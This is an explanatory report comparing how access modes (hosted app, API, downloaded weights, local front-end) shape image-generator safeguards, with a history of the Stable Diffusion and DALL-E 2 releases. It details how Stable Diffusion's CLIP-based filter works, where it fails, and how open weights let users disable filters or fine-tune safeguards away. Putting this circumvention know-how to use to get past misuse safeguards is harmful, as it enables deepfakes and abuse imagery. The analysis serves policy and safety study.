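# How access mode shapes which safeguards are possible for generative models

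## The access modes and where each safeguard runs

A generative model is a program that has learned from a very large collection of examples to produce new text, images, sound or video on request. People use these models in four main ways, called access modes. With a hosted app, they type into a website or phone app while the model runs on a company's servers. With an API (application programming interface), another company's software sends the requests to those servers. Some developers also let the public download the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run it. A local front-end adds an ordinary user interface to downloaded weights, so people can run the model without programming.

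The developer is the organisation that trained the model, the operator runs the computer on which the model executes, and the user asks for the output. When somebody makes a picture in ChatGPT, OpenAI is both developer and operator. Somebody who makes a picture at home from downloaded weights is both user and operator. Most safeguards against misuse, such as filters and usage caps, are separate programs that run alongside the model, and the operator decides whether to run them.

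### How a text-to-image model works

Much of the evidence on access and safeguards comes from Stable Diffusion, an image model whose weights have been publicly downloadable since 2022. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) describes its underlying design.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the software takes a picture, mixes in random noise, and has a neural network guess the noise from the spoiled picture and its caption. Training then adjusts the network to make the average error small:

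$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $z_t$ the noisy picture at noise level $t$, $y$ the caption, $\tau_\theta$ the text encoder that turns the caption into numbers, and $\epsilon_\theta$ the network's estimate of the noise. A network that estimates the noise well can also generate a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time.

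Doing this on full-size pictures is slow. Rombach and colleagues estimated that generating 50,000 images with an earlier model took about five days on one data-centre graphics card. To speed this up, they used an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a picture and a decoder restores it. The model removes noise from the compressed version, and the decoder runs once, at the end.

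*Stable Diffusion with Diffusers* (2022), a tutorial from Hugging Face, which runs a large site for downloading models, describes how the trained system turns a prompt into a picture. The text encoder converts the prompt into a table of 77 by 768 numbers, and the software generates a 64 × 64 grid of random noise. A network called U-Net uses the prompt's numbers to predict the noise in the grid, and a small algorithm subtracts part of that noise. The software repeats these two steps about 50 times. The decoder then expands the grid into a picture of 512 × 512 pixels.

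Stable Diffusion 3 and Flux have since replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and several newer models have much larger text encoders (*Ultra-High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, 2025). Some hosted generators are part of a general-purpose chat model. OpenAI built image generation directly into GPT-4o, for example, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). Which safeguards are possible depends less on the architecture than on where the weights are held.

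The compression also made the model small enough for a home computer, which raised the question of access. CompVis, the research group that published the weights, explains in its *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* how to run the model on a graphics card with less than 10 GB of memory. By contrast, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, estimated that running Meta's large language model Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware takes at least eight data-centre cards, which cost about $200,000 before servers, so few people can use its public weights at home. Image models have remained affordable to run at home. *The Weight Is Over* (2026) brings FLUX.2-klein, a recent open-weight image model, to a wide range of consumer graphics cards, partly by replacing its 4-billion-parameter text encoder with a small translator.

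Anyone who has the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning means further training, usually on a small set of new examples. It can teach a model a drawing style or a person's face, or remove a behavior that the developer trained in. Adapters do the same with less computation. The most common kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of numbers that the software adds to those weights when it loads the model. People can share these numbers as a small file, separately from the model.

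### One request through a hosted service

ChatGPT Images 2.5, one of OpenAI's 2026 image generators, is a good example of a hosted service because OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes most of its safety layers. Services differ in the details and the exact order, but a request typically goes through these steps:

1. The user signs in, which ties the request to an account.
2. A rate limit caps how many requests that account can make in a given time.
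3. Input filters check the request. At OpenAI, a language model first judges the prompt and refuses it if it breaks the rules. A second model then examines the text together with any uploaded pictures, and can stop the process.
4. The image model generates a picture.
5. An output filter examines the picture before the user sees it. OpenAI uses the same second model for this.
6. The server marks the picture. OpenAI attaches provenance metadata, a signed record of how the file came about, in the industry's C2PA format. It also adds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind that sits in the image itself.
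7. The service keeps a log for later review. OpenAI describes such review, by automated systems and people, for signs of biological misuse, and suspends some of the accounts that show a pattern of it.
8. The picture arrives on the user's screen.

Only the fourth step needs the image model. OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts it had written to produce forbidden images. With the more precise of its two models, 77.0% of the prompts ended in a harmless picture, the filters blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% led to a forbidden picture that reached the user. For sexual content, the filters blocked 89.1% and only 10.4% ended in a harmless picture. Nearly all of the visible protection in that category therefore came from software around the model, though the figures don't show what the model would have done on its own, since some blocks come before it draws anything.

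An API request takes much the same route, except that another company's software stands between the user and the operator. That company, the API customer, gets some of the controls. OpenAI's guide for these customers, *Image generation*, lists two levels of filtering, "auto" and the less restrictive "low", and no way to turn filtering off. OpenAI also recommends, but does not require, that customers attach a scrambled identifier for each of their users. Without one, the operator may see only that the requests come from a single business. OpenAI may also require the customer to verify its organisation before granting access to the image models.

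Google gave customers a longer list of settings for Imagen, an earlier family of image models. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* lists settings for how aggressively to filter outputs and whether the model may draw people. According to Firebase's *ImagenGenerationConfig interface*, a reference page from Google's app-building service, customers could even turn off the watermark, though it was always on through a different Google interface to the same models. These settings are now mostly of historical interest, because Firebase announced that Imagen would shut down from as early as June 2026. The protection an API provides therefore depends on which settings the operator lets customers change, and the operator can later withdraw that control.

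### The same request on the user's own machine

Now suppose the user has downloaded Stable Diffusion and types the same prompt at home. The text encoder, the 50 or so rounds of noise removal and the decoder work as before, and the picture is saved to the user's own disk.

Almost every other safeguard is gone or optional. The user may have needed an account to download the weights, but nobody checks it when the user generates an image. The only rate limit is the speed of the graphics card. Nobody else receives a log. There is no input filter unless the user installs one.

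The original release included an output filter and a watermark. The README for the original code, in a copy held by Hugging Face, places both in the "reference sampling script", the sample program that CompVis supplied for running the model. The filter is a separate program that checks the finished image, and the person who runs the script decides whether to keep it. Hugging Face's tutorial explains that users get a black image when the filter detects explicit content, but it misleadingly describes the filter as "built inside the model". The tutorial lists the parts needed to generate an image as a text encoder, a U-Net, a decoder and two helper components, none of which is a filter.

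Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that filters can be very valuable to release alongside open weights, but anyone with access to the model can trivially disable them. The people who benefit are those who want the filters, such as a company building a product for schools or a user who would rather not see explicit images by accident.

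That leaves safeguards inside the weights. For example, a developer can remove harmful pictures from the training data so that the model never learns to draw them well. Such a safeguard comes with the downloaded model and can't be switched off, but fine-tuning can weaken it. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". Methods for doing this exist, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls them "early-stage and technically demanding".

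A safeguard constrains a user only if it runs on a computer the user does not control, or if it is built into the weights and hard to remove.

A safeguard that binds may still fail. *Beyond the Binary* points out that people keep finding prompts that get around the protections of even heavily defended closed models. Some operators also let API customers fine-tune a closed model on the operator's servers, which changes its weights. Solaiman and colleagues cite research in which this overrode the model's guardrails, sometimes without any bad intent. The rule also covers only technical control. A licence can forbid a use under any access mode, but it can't be enforced until someone notices the violation, and nobody monitors how a model is used on a home computer.

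### Solaiman's gradient of release

People often discuss all this as a choice between "open" and "closed" models. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, replaced that choice with six levels, based on how developers had released their systems between 2018 and 2022:

- Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system. Google's original Imagen was an example when Google announced it.
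- Gradual or staged release: the developer opens the system in steps and studies the risks in between. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months of 2019.
- Hosted access: users can send requests and receive results through an interface, as with the image generator Midjourney.
- Cloud-based or API access: outside software can query the model, and sometimes fine-tune it, while the operator can still track activity and limit it.
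- Downloadable access: the weights are available, but other components, such as the training data, may not be.
- Fully open: everything is available, including the training data and code. The language model GPT-J is one of Solaiman's examples.

Hosted apps and APIs each match one level. Downloadable weights cover the last two, because also releasing the training data and code matters a great deal to researchers and auditors but doesn't change who controls the computer the model runs on. The first two levels aren't access modes in the same sense, because a fully closed model has no outside users and a staged release is a schedule for moving between the other levels.

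Solaiman treats gating, or selecting who gets access, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with several of these levels. Gating works much better for a hosted service, where the operator can revoke a user's access, than for a download, where it relies on every recipient keeping the file private. Brammer (2023), in *How Does Access Impact Risk?*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, recounts that Meta offered its language model LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and that the weights leaked online one week after Meta began taking requests. Brammer's gradient has seven levels and separates gated from non-gated downloads. The LLaMA leak suggests that this distinction may not last long for a model that many people want.

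Local front-ends appear on neither gradient, which seems right because they are not a form of release. Two years after the original paper, Solaiman and colleagues distinguished whether a developer has made a model available from whether people can use it, which also depends on hardware, skill and the quality of the interface. A front-end makes an available model easier to use. The Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion v1-1 lists two, Draw Things and DiffusionBee, as local apps for the model. A front-end gives the user no control that a programmer with the same weights lacked, but it greatly increases the number of people who can exercise that control. Solaiman and colleagues warn that this includes malicious users with little technical skill. The front-end's author also chooses the defaults, which many users will never change.

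### Two mixed cases

A company can also download open weights and offer the model as a hosted app or an API. Hugging Face notes that Stable Diffusion's licence permits this as long as the company passes on the same restrictions on use. The operator is then neither the developer nor the user. It can run every safeguard in the hosted sequence, and it has reason to, since CompVis warns that the model is "not fit for product use without additional safety mechanisms and considerations". Those safeguards restrict the company's customers just as OpenAI's restrict ChatGPT users. But a customer who runs into a filter can look for a more permissive host or download the same weights and run the model themselves, and the developer can do little about either.

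Renting a server is closer to running the model at home. The cloud company owns the machine and can close the account, but the renter chooses the software and whether it includes a filter, so for most purposes here the renter is the operator.

The other mixed case is a closed model that ships inside a phone or computer. *SnapGen++* (2026) is one recent attempt to bring high-quality image generation to such devices. The weights are stored on the user's device, but the manufacturer's software loads them and can run a filter before and after generation. The manufacturer may also encrypt the weights. Solaiman describes one scheme in which a model works only on trusted hardware, but also cites a finding that many existing protections of this kind fail when attacked.

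The user only partly controls a phone that runs the model under a manufacturer's lock. They cannot turn off the filter while the lock holds, but if someone extracts the weights and shares them, the model becomes open-weight. Monitoring is weak even with the lock intact, because the phone can generate pictures without contacting a server.

### Who can switch each safeguard off

The table below covers the four plain access modes. In the first two columns, the operator is a company, and "customer" means the business that uses its API. In the last two, the user is the operator. The entries for watermarks and metadata cover only whether the software adds a mark. Under any access mode, the user can try to remove the mark once the file is on their computer.

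| Safeguard | Hosted app | API | Downloaded weights | Local front-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account check | Operator | Operator | None when generating | None needed when generating |
| Rate limit | Operator | Operator | None | None |
| Input filter | Operator | Operator; customer may loosen it | User | User; author sets default |
| Output filter | Operator | Operator; customer may loosen it | User | User; author sets default |
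| Watermark | Operator | Operator; sometimes customer | User | User; author sets default |
| Provenance metadata | Operator | Operator | User | User; author sets default |
| Log for review | Operator | Operator | User | User |
| Safeguards in the weights | Operator | Operator; customer in part, if fine-tuning is on offer | User, by fine-tuning | User, by fine-tuning or an adapter |
| Revocation (ending access) | Operator | Operator | Cannot reach existing copies | Cannot reach existing copies |

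## Image generators from web demos to downloadable weights

Between early 2021 and the end of 2022, image generators appeared under all four access modes, and developers with models of similar ability made opposite choices within months of each other. This history allows only a rough comparison of those choices, because the systems also differed in image quality and training data.

### Shared notebooks and GLIDE

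At the start of 2021, OpenAI announced the first DALL-E, which generated images from text, but did not let the public use it. OpenAI did open-source CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, according to the timeline in its *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022).

Hobbyists soon used CLIP to generate images by combining it with VQGAN, an image network that Patrick Esser, Robin Rombach and a colleague had built at Heidelberg University. The software started from a random picture, used CLIP to score how well it matched the prompt, and adjusted VQGAN's input numbers to raise the score. After hundreds of rounds, the picture roughly matched the prompt.

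People shared the method as notebooks, web documents containing code that anyone could open and run, usually on a graphics card provided remotely by Google's Colab service. Users therefore operated the generator themselves, as they would on a rented server, and the notebooks typically had no filter on prompts or images.

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) write in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that VQGAN+CLIP required extensive technical expertise and left visual artefacts that marked its pictures as synthetic. The claim about expertise seems overstated, since the notebook ran at the press of a few buttons, although good results took patience. The artefacts probably did more to limit harm than the need for expertise, because few people would have mistaken the output for a photograph.

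In late 2021 OpenAI took a more cautious approach to open release, keeping the full 3.5-billion-parameter version of its GLIDE model private and letting the public download a version with only 300 million parameters. OpenAI had removed pictures of people, violent images and some hate symbols from the smaller model's training data. Because users ran this model themselves, no operator could block their requests, and the safeguard had to be in the weights. A model trained on very few pictures of people could not draw them well. But the smaller model was also worse at drawing in general, so even if nobody misused it, that would be little evidence that filtering the data would have been enough for a stronger model.

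### DALL-E mini, later Craiyon

The engineer Boris Dayma and a group of volunteers started DALL-E mini in the summer of 2021 as an open imitation of OpenAI's DALL-E. Most people used it through a free web page on Hugging Face. Weights & Biases' *Stable Diffusion Gets Public Release* credits DALL-E mini's spread to Gradio, a tool for building simple web forms for models. Visitors could type a prompt without signing up and receive a grid of nine small pictures. The page became hugely popular in June 2022, and Dayma's team renamed it Craiyon after OpenAI objected to the name.

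DALL-E mini was available both as a web demo and as downloadable weights. Visitors to the web page could use only what the team chose to run, and the overloaded servers slowed their use somewhat as a rate limit would. People who downloaded the weights faced neither constraint. The weights came with a model card, a page of documentation, which asked people not to create images that others would foreseeably find disturbing or that were cruel to individuals, but nothing enforced this on a user's own computer.

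DALL-E mini was harmless mainly because its images were poor. Faces came out smeared, and people shared the results largely because they were funny.

### Imagen and Midjourney

Google announced Imagen in May 2022 with a paper and selected pictures, but let nobody outside the company use it. One reason it gave was that some of the training data came from LAION-400M, a collection of captioned pictures from the web. ActuIA, a French AI news site, describes LAION-400M as known to contain pornographic and racist material. With no outside users, Google didn't need accounts, filters or watermarks. But outside researchers couldn't test the model and had to rely on Google's account of what it could do. Solaiman notes that announcements of this kind can be cherry-picked, for example by showing only animals or human silhouettes.

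Like OpenAI, Midjourney, a small independent company, kept its model weights private. Users typed prompts to a bot in the chat app Discord, and Midjourney ran the model and returned the pictures. In the ordinary channels, other members could see the results. Because Midjourney ran the model itself, it could block prompts and ban users, as OpenAI could. But The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022) reported that Midjourney allowed images of prominent people, which DALL-E 2 did not.

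### DALL-E 2 from invited preview to API

OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 in stages and ran the model on its own servers throughout.

- **April 2022:** a research preview for 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. OpenAI then added up to 1,000 people a week.
- **20 July:** a paid beta, with invitations for one million people from the waiting list.
- **September:** open sign-up. By then more than 1.5 million users were making over 2 million images a day.
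- **November:** a general API, about seven months after the preview. OpenAI had been testing it with several business customers in September.

(OpenAI's own timeline lists the preview under March and the paid beta under June. The same post says April in its main text, and the announcement of the beta carries the date 20 July.)

The safeguards were extensive from the start. Kamachee and colleagues list filtered training data, an independent red team (people who try to make the system misbehave), and filters on both prompts and finished images. Users had to register with a verified email address and say how they planned to use the model, and OpenAI suspended accounts for suspicious activity.

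By July 2022 OpenAI had added more safeguards. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) describes rejecting uploaded pictures with realistic faces, blocking attempts to depict public figures, and using unspecified "advanced techniques" against photorealistic faces of real people. OpenAI also made the pictures show a more varied population when a prompt named a person's role but no race or gender, such as "CEO". It could make such changes for every user at once because every request passed through its servers. It could also watch how people used the preview before inviting a million more, and it said the preview helped it improve its filters.

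Payment limited use as well. New users got 50 free credits in the first month and 15 in each later month. Each credit covered one prompt, which produced four pictures, so after the first month a user who never paid could make about 60 pictures a month. Another 115 credits cost $15, or about three cents a picture. OpenAI's September figures imply an average of a little over one picture per user per day.

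### Stable Diffusion, August 2022

Stability AI, a start-up that supplied the computing power, developed Stable Diffusion with researchers from the video company Runway, LMU Munich and two open research groups, EleutherAI and LAION. Stability AI planned from the beginning to publish the weights. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, told the press that AI enthusiasts who did not trust the public were "paternalistic and somewhat condescending". He accepted that some people would misuse the model but expected a large open community to develop countermeasures.

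The release took less than two weeks:

- **Before 10 August:** Stability AI ran the model itself for invited testers on Discord and let in new ones in waves. It counted more than 10,000 testers, who were making 1.7 million images a day. That is about 170 each, far more than DALL-E 2's paying users would make, though these were enthusiasts.
- **10 August:** the research release. In Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, the company published the code, but researchers had to request the weights. The licence allowed research only and forbade recipients to pass the weights on without explicit consent.
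- **18 August:** ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) reported that just over a thousand researchers had access and that Stability AI expected a public release "in the coming weeks". It also noted that the model lacked DALL-E 2's filters.
- **Between about 17 and 21 August:** somebody posted the weights on the message board 4chan.
- **19 August:** the developers added a safety classifier, an output filter that blacks out explicit pictures. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, point out that the research release had gone without it until then, three days before the public launch. The file history of CompVis' *stable-diffusion-v1-4* (2022) shows that the classifier's own weights arrived on 20 August.
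- **By 21 August:** anyone could log in to DreamStudio, Stability AI's hosted app, and try the model for free or buy about 1,000 prompts for just under $12. DreamStudio restricted sexual and violent prompts.
- **22 August:** the public release. Anyone could now download the weights.

### Dating the leak

Solaiman writes that the weights leaked 12 days after the first hosted release. Twelve days after 10 August is 22 August, when the weights were public anyway. Rando and colleagues give 12 days as the gap between the research release and the public release, so Solaiman may have confused the two events. The figure could be right if Solaiman counted from the earlier Discord test.

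The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, about 4chan users who used the leaked model to make pornographic deepfakes of celebrities, is dated 17 August. But the entry relies on a single press report about the model's first week, so it is not strong evidence for the exact day.

The Decoder's launch report, *DALL-E 2 open-source alternative Stable Diffusion is now available*, is the most useful source and puts the leak "less than a week ago". The article includes a social media post from 23 August, so the leak probably happened no earlier than 17 August, and it clearly preceded the public release on 22 August. The date in the incident database is therefore possible but early in that range. Whatever the exact date, the weights leaked about a week or slightly more after the research release.

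The Decoder also reports that the copy of Stable Diffusion on 4chan was an older version. Researchers had received version 1.3 and the public got version 1.4, so the leak probably came from someone with research access. The access controls consisted of a request form and a licence, and about a thousand people had access when the model leaked. Meta's LLaMA leaked in much the same way six months later.

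The leak made the weights available without controls only a few days early, since Stability AI was about to publish them anyway. It is better evidence about gated downloads in general than about the harm from Stable Diffusion. The leak might have mattered much more if the developers had used the research period to look for problems and found a reason not to publish the weights.

### What shipped on 22 August

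Esser (2022), in *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License*, recorded the changes that turned the research release into a public one. The old documentation said the developers were giving the weights only to academic researchers who asked, "to prevent misuse and harm". The new version applied the same phrase to the licence's restrictions. In 12 days the developers had replaced a limit on who could have the model with promises about how people would use it.

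The new licence allowed commercial use but prohibited using the model to break the law, exploit minors, spread harmful falsehoods, harass people or give medical advice, among other things. The developers took the misuse section of their model card from DALL-E mini's and noted that it applied "in the same way" to Stable Diffusion. That seems too relaxed, because Stable Diffusion could make pictures that people might believe.

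Esser's update also added the safety classifier and an invisible watermark to the sample script. In *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, Stability AI described the classifier as removing outputs that "may not be desired by the model user" and told users they could readily adjust its settings. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) reports that users easily got around the classifier because they had the weights.

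As far as is publicly known, Stability AI had done much less testing for misuse than OpenAI. Its 10,000 testers produced many images, but Kamachee and colleagues found no public report of red-teaming for sexual images of real people. Rando and colleagues argue that staged releases can help developers understand a model's limits before everyone has it. Twelve days gave Stability AI little time to do this, and the developers added their main technical safeguard in the last three days.

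Users could do far more with Stable Diffusion than with any hosted rival. The Decoder reported that a browser interface for running it at home appeared within hours of the launch. *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (Willison, 2022), written a week after the launch, describes people turning crude sketches into detailed scenes, building a Photoshop plugin, and getting the model to run on Apple laptops. Willison, a programmer, had tried to recreate photographs with DALL-E but could not get the exact composition from text alone. Because Stable Diffusion's weights were public, people who wanted a feature such as sketch input did not have to wait for the developer to build it.

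### What the comparison can show

The cleanest comparison is between DreamStudio and the downloaded weights. Stability AI offered both in the same week, and they used essentially the same model, so neither training data nor picture quality can explain why their safeguards differed. DreamStudio required users to log in and eventually to pay, and it blocked certain prompts. The same person running the weights at home faced none of these limits. The access mode therefore determined which safeguards applied to the user, but how much extra harm followed is unknown because nobody compared what the two groups made.

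For harm, people usually compare Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 2. Kamachee and colleagues report that researchers got some explicit pictures out of DALL-E 2 despite its filters, but they know of no evidence that anyone used it successfully at scale to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) of particular people. Models derived from Stable Diffusion 1 became effective tools for exactly that. The contrast is large, but access is only one of the differences between the two systems:

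| System | Weights public by the end of 2022 | Picture quality | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN+CLIP | Yes | Low, visibly synthetic | Varied by notebook |
| GLIDE | Small version only | Low in the public version | People and violence removed from the public version |
| DALL-E mini | Yes | Low | Captioned pictures from the web |
| Imagen | No | High | Partly LAION-400M |
| Midjourney | No | High | Undisclosed |
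| DALL-E 2 | No | High | Most explicit material removed |
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Yes | High | LAION-5B, including adult material |

LAION-5B contains adult material, according to Stable Diffusion's model card on Hugging Face, and later investigations also found child sexual abuse material in it. OpenAI had removed the most explicit pictures before training DALL-E 2. Differences in training data may therefore explain some of the gap in misuse. Rando and colleagues think that careful selection of training data would probably prevent unsafe uses much better than any output filter. Kamachee and colleagues attribute the harm to models that combined pornographic training data, open weights and weak safeguards, without trying to separate these causes.

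A good test would need a model with high picture quality, public weights and carefully filtered training data. No system in the table has all three. GLIDE's training data was carefully filtered, but its picture quality was not high. Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022 with more explicit material removed from its training data, came closer.

The early image generators VQGAN+CLIP and DALL-E mini had public weights but did not cause a wave of convincing deepfakes, mostly because neither could draw a convincing person. Their record is therefore not evidence that open release is safe for better models. Google and Stability AI both trained models on LAION's web pictures, and Google gave the contents of that data as a reason to keep its model, Imagen, private.

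Still, access probably mattered in its own right, because users can fine-tune a model when they have its weights. Kamachee and colleagues write that people who misused Stable Diffusion at first mostly targeted celebrities, whom the model had already seen in training. In September 2022, a method called DreamBooth let users teach it a new face from three to five photographs, which extended the threat to private individuals. DreamBooth requires changing the model's weights, which DALL-E 2's users could not do, whatever was in its training data.

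Public weights also allowed scrutiny that hosted systems did not. Rando and colleagues worked out from the published code which concepts the safety classifier looked for and found that it ignored violence altogether. They criticize OpenAI for never saying exactly which concepts DALL-E 2's filter blocked. Outsiders could test that filter only by sending it prompts.

Stable Diffusion also affected the other systems. By 23 August, the day after Stable Diffusion's public release, Midjourney had a test version that used it as a component. OpenAI dropped its waiting list about a month later. It credited better safety systems, but a free competitor may also have made the list harder to justify. OpenAI's filters still applied to everyone who used DALL-E 2, but a user whose prompt was rejected could now try it on Stable Diffusion.

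## Filters on prompts and images

Input filters use less compute than output filters because the image model never runs on a blocked request, but they have to predict from the request what the model will draw. Output filters check the actual picture, though they can still miss what makes it objectionable, for example when an ordinary-looking portrait is an unwanted edit of someone's photograph.

Stable Diffusion's original release had only an output filter. ChatGPT Images 2.5, four years later, has both kinds.

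### How Stable Diffusion's filter works

The filter uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. CLIP turns a picture or a piece of text into an embedding, in this case a list of 768 numbers. OpenAI trained it to give matching pictures and captions similar embeddings, so the embedding of a picture of a naked person should be close to that of the word "nude". The filter measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

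The filter's makers chose 17 words and phrases, ran them through CLIP and stored the resulting embeddings, each with its own threshold. They also stored three "special care" concepts, all of which describe children. Rando and colleagues worked out the procedure from the code:

1. The filter computes the CLIP embedding of the finished picture.
2. It compares this embedding with the three special care concepts. If the picture is close enough to any of them, the filter becomes slightly stricter in the next step.
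3. It compares the picture with the 17 main concepts.
4. If the picture is too close to even one of the 17, the software replaces it with a black image.

As a formula, the filter blocks a picture if

$$\frac{v \cdot c_i}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert c_i \rVert} - t_i + a > 0$$

for at least one of the 17 concepts. Here $v$ is the picture's embedding, $c_i$ is the stored embedding of concept $i$, and $t_i$ is that concept's threshold. The adjustment $a$ is 0.01 if the picture matched a special care concept and 0 otherwise. (The pseudocode in Rando and colleagues' appendix has these two values the wrong way round. Their main text and the code from Hugging Face (2023) agree that a match makes the filter stricter.)

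The following example uses two concepts instead of 17. Its numbers are invented, but the real thresholds also lie between 0.18 and 0.22.

| Concept | Similarity | Threshold | Score without special care match | Score with special care match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.184 | 0.190 | −0.006 | +0.004 |
| Second | 0.150 | 0.210 | −0.060 | −0.050 |

Both scores are negative without a special care match, so the user gets the picture. A match raises the first score above zero, and the user gets a black image instead. A match alone never blocks a picture, so an ordinary picture of a child can pass.

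According to a comment in Hugging Face's code, operators can make the whole filter stricter by starting with a larger adjustment, though this also blocks more harmless pictures.

### What the filter covered

All 17 concepts concern nudity or sex, so the filter ignored violence, even in pictures of children. The special care rule only lowers the thresholds for sexual concepts, so it didn't catch violence either. The filter also didn't restrict realistic pictures of real people. Rando and colleagues concluded that it was probably unsuitable for applications with high safety standards. A company using it for a children's drawing app, for example, would have needed another filter for violence, but the documentation didn't mention this.

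The filter also blocked harmless pictures. When Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, it blocked 8 of 15 attempts, although none of the pictures was explicit. It blocked none when they replaced the name with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". They attribute this to CLIP placing pictures of Trump close to the concept "nsfw" (not safe for work). The filter also flagged some abstract images as nude.

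The figure of eight out of 15 comes from a single prompt that Rando and colleagues came across by chance, so it can't be taken as the filter's general error rate. Even for that prompt, so small a sample is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 79%. Still, the contrast with the other names suggests that the filter treated one person differently for no good reason. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, 2023) also reports that the built-in filter raised too many false alarms, and uses two other classifiers to count inappropriate pictures, but it describes the filter as suitable for warning users.

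### Training a filter on pictures

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes an output filter for sexual content that also begins with a CLIP embedding. OpenAI trained a small additional network to score the embedding, using pictures already labelled as acceptable or not, so the filter doesn't rely on comparisons with a short list of stored phrases.

OpenAI first labelled each picture according to whether a text filter had flagged its prompt, but many labels were wrong because flagged prompts often produced harmless pictures. Blocking such harmless requests is also a reason not to rely on input filters alone. After people had reviewed 1,024 of the pictures to find a sensible cut-off, OpenAI relabelled the pictures with help from a Microsoft image-checking service.

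The early classifier also missed pictures in which only a small area was explicit. To correct this, OpenAI made training examples by pasting part of an explicit picture into a harmless one. It also pasted harmless patches into other pictures, so that the network couldn't rely on signs of pasting to identify explicit ones. OpenAI also had the filter check three overlapping parts of each picture and keep the worst score.

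OpenAI's original classifier caught one of 64 difficult pictures, many of them with small explicit areas, and the final version caught 50. On another test set, the share of harmless pictures wrongly flagged fell from 22.3% to 10.4%, while the share of explicit pictures caught stayed at about 88%. Ordinary pictures might be easier to classify than those in the test sets.

OpenAI also put several checks in front of the image model. ChatGPT could refuse a request, classifiers checked the user's messages, and blocklists covered particular words. ChatGPT then rewrote the prompt and removed the names of public figures. Even so, in an early trial with more than 100,000 requests, just under 2.6% of the pictures showed public figures, sometimes when the user hadn't named one. OpenAI responded with more refusals, a longer blocklist and an output filter for public figures, which was the only one of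 the three that could catch public figures the user hadn't named.

Input filters can also miss requests that use harmless words to describe something that looks like forbidden content. OpenAI saw this in testing and took it as a reason to use several layers of safeguards.

DALL·E 3 used its output filter to guide image generation as well as to block images. When the filter flagged an image as sexual, the system ran the prompt again and used the filter's classifier to steer denoising away from such content. OpenAI reports that this helped with innocent prompts that had produced suggestive images.

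### Refusals and blocks in ChatGPT Images 2.5

By September 2026, OpenAI was using language models for much of this work. ChatGPT Images 2.5 can refuse a request before generation, block its inputs or block the finished picture. Both kinds of block use what OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model. It considers the text and any uploaded pictures together, because a harmless photograph and a harmless-sounding instruction can produce a malicious edit.

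OpenAI had measured how much each layer contributed in a very similar system five months earlier. For OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), the company generated 3,112 pictures from prompts that it had written to break its rules. An automated grader judged each picture ten times and found that 685 broke the rules. OpenAI then checked which of these the prompt filters and the image filter would each have caught. Its figures imply this breakdown:

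| Which filters would have caught the picture | Forbidden pictures |
|---|---|
| Both | 469 |
| Image filter only | 129 |
| Prompt filters only | 60 |
| Neither | 27 |

The image filter was more effective than the prompt filters, but alone it would have missed 87 forbidden pictures. The prompt filters were well worth adding, because they reduced that to 27. If the two layers had failed independently, about 20 pictures would have got past both, so they shared only a few weaknesses.

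Images 2.0 also had a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasoned before drawing. OpenAI had trained it to turn forbidden requests into acceptable pictures, so only 6.7% of its pictures broke the rules, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode. The filters caught 87.5% of the rule-breaking pictures in thinking mode and 96.1% in the ordinary mode. But the share of all pictures that broke the rules and got past the filters was almost the same, at 0.8% in thinking mode and 0.9% in the ordinary mode. A filter's catch rate can therefore fall without the service becoming less safe, if the model has already dealt with the easier cases.

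### What the 1.09% figure means

For Images 2.5, OpenAI again used prompts that it had written to produce forbidden pictures. With Sunburst, the more precise of its two image models, 1.09% of them ended with an unsafe picture that would have reached the user. The results varied a lot by subject:

| Subject | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
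| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
| Other | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
| All subjects | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

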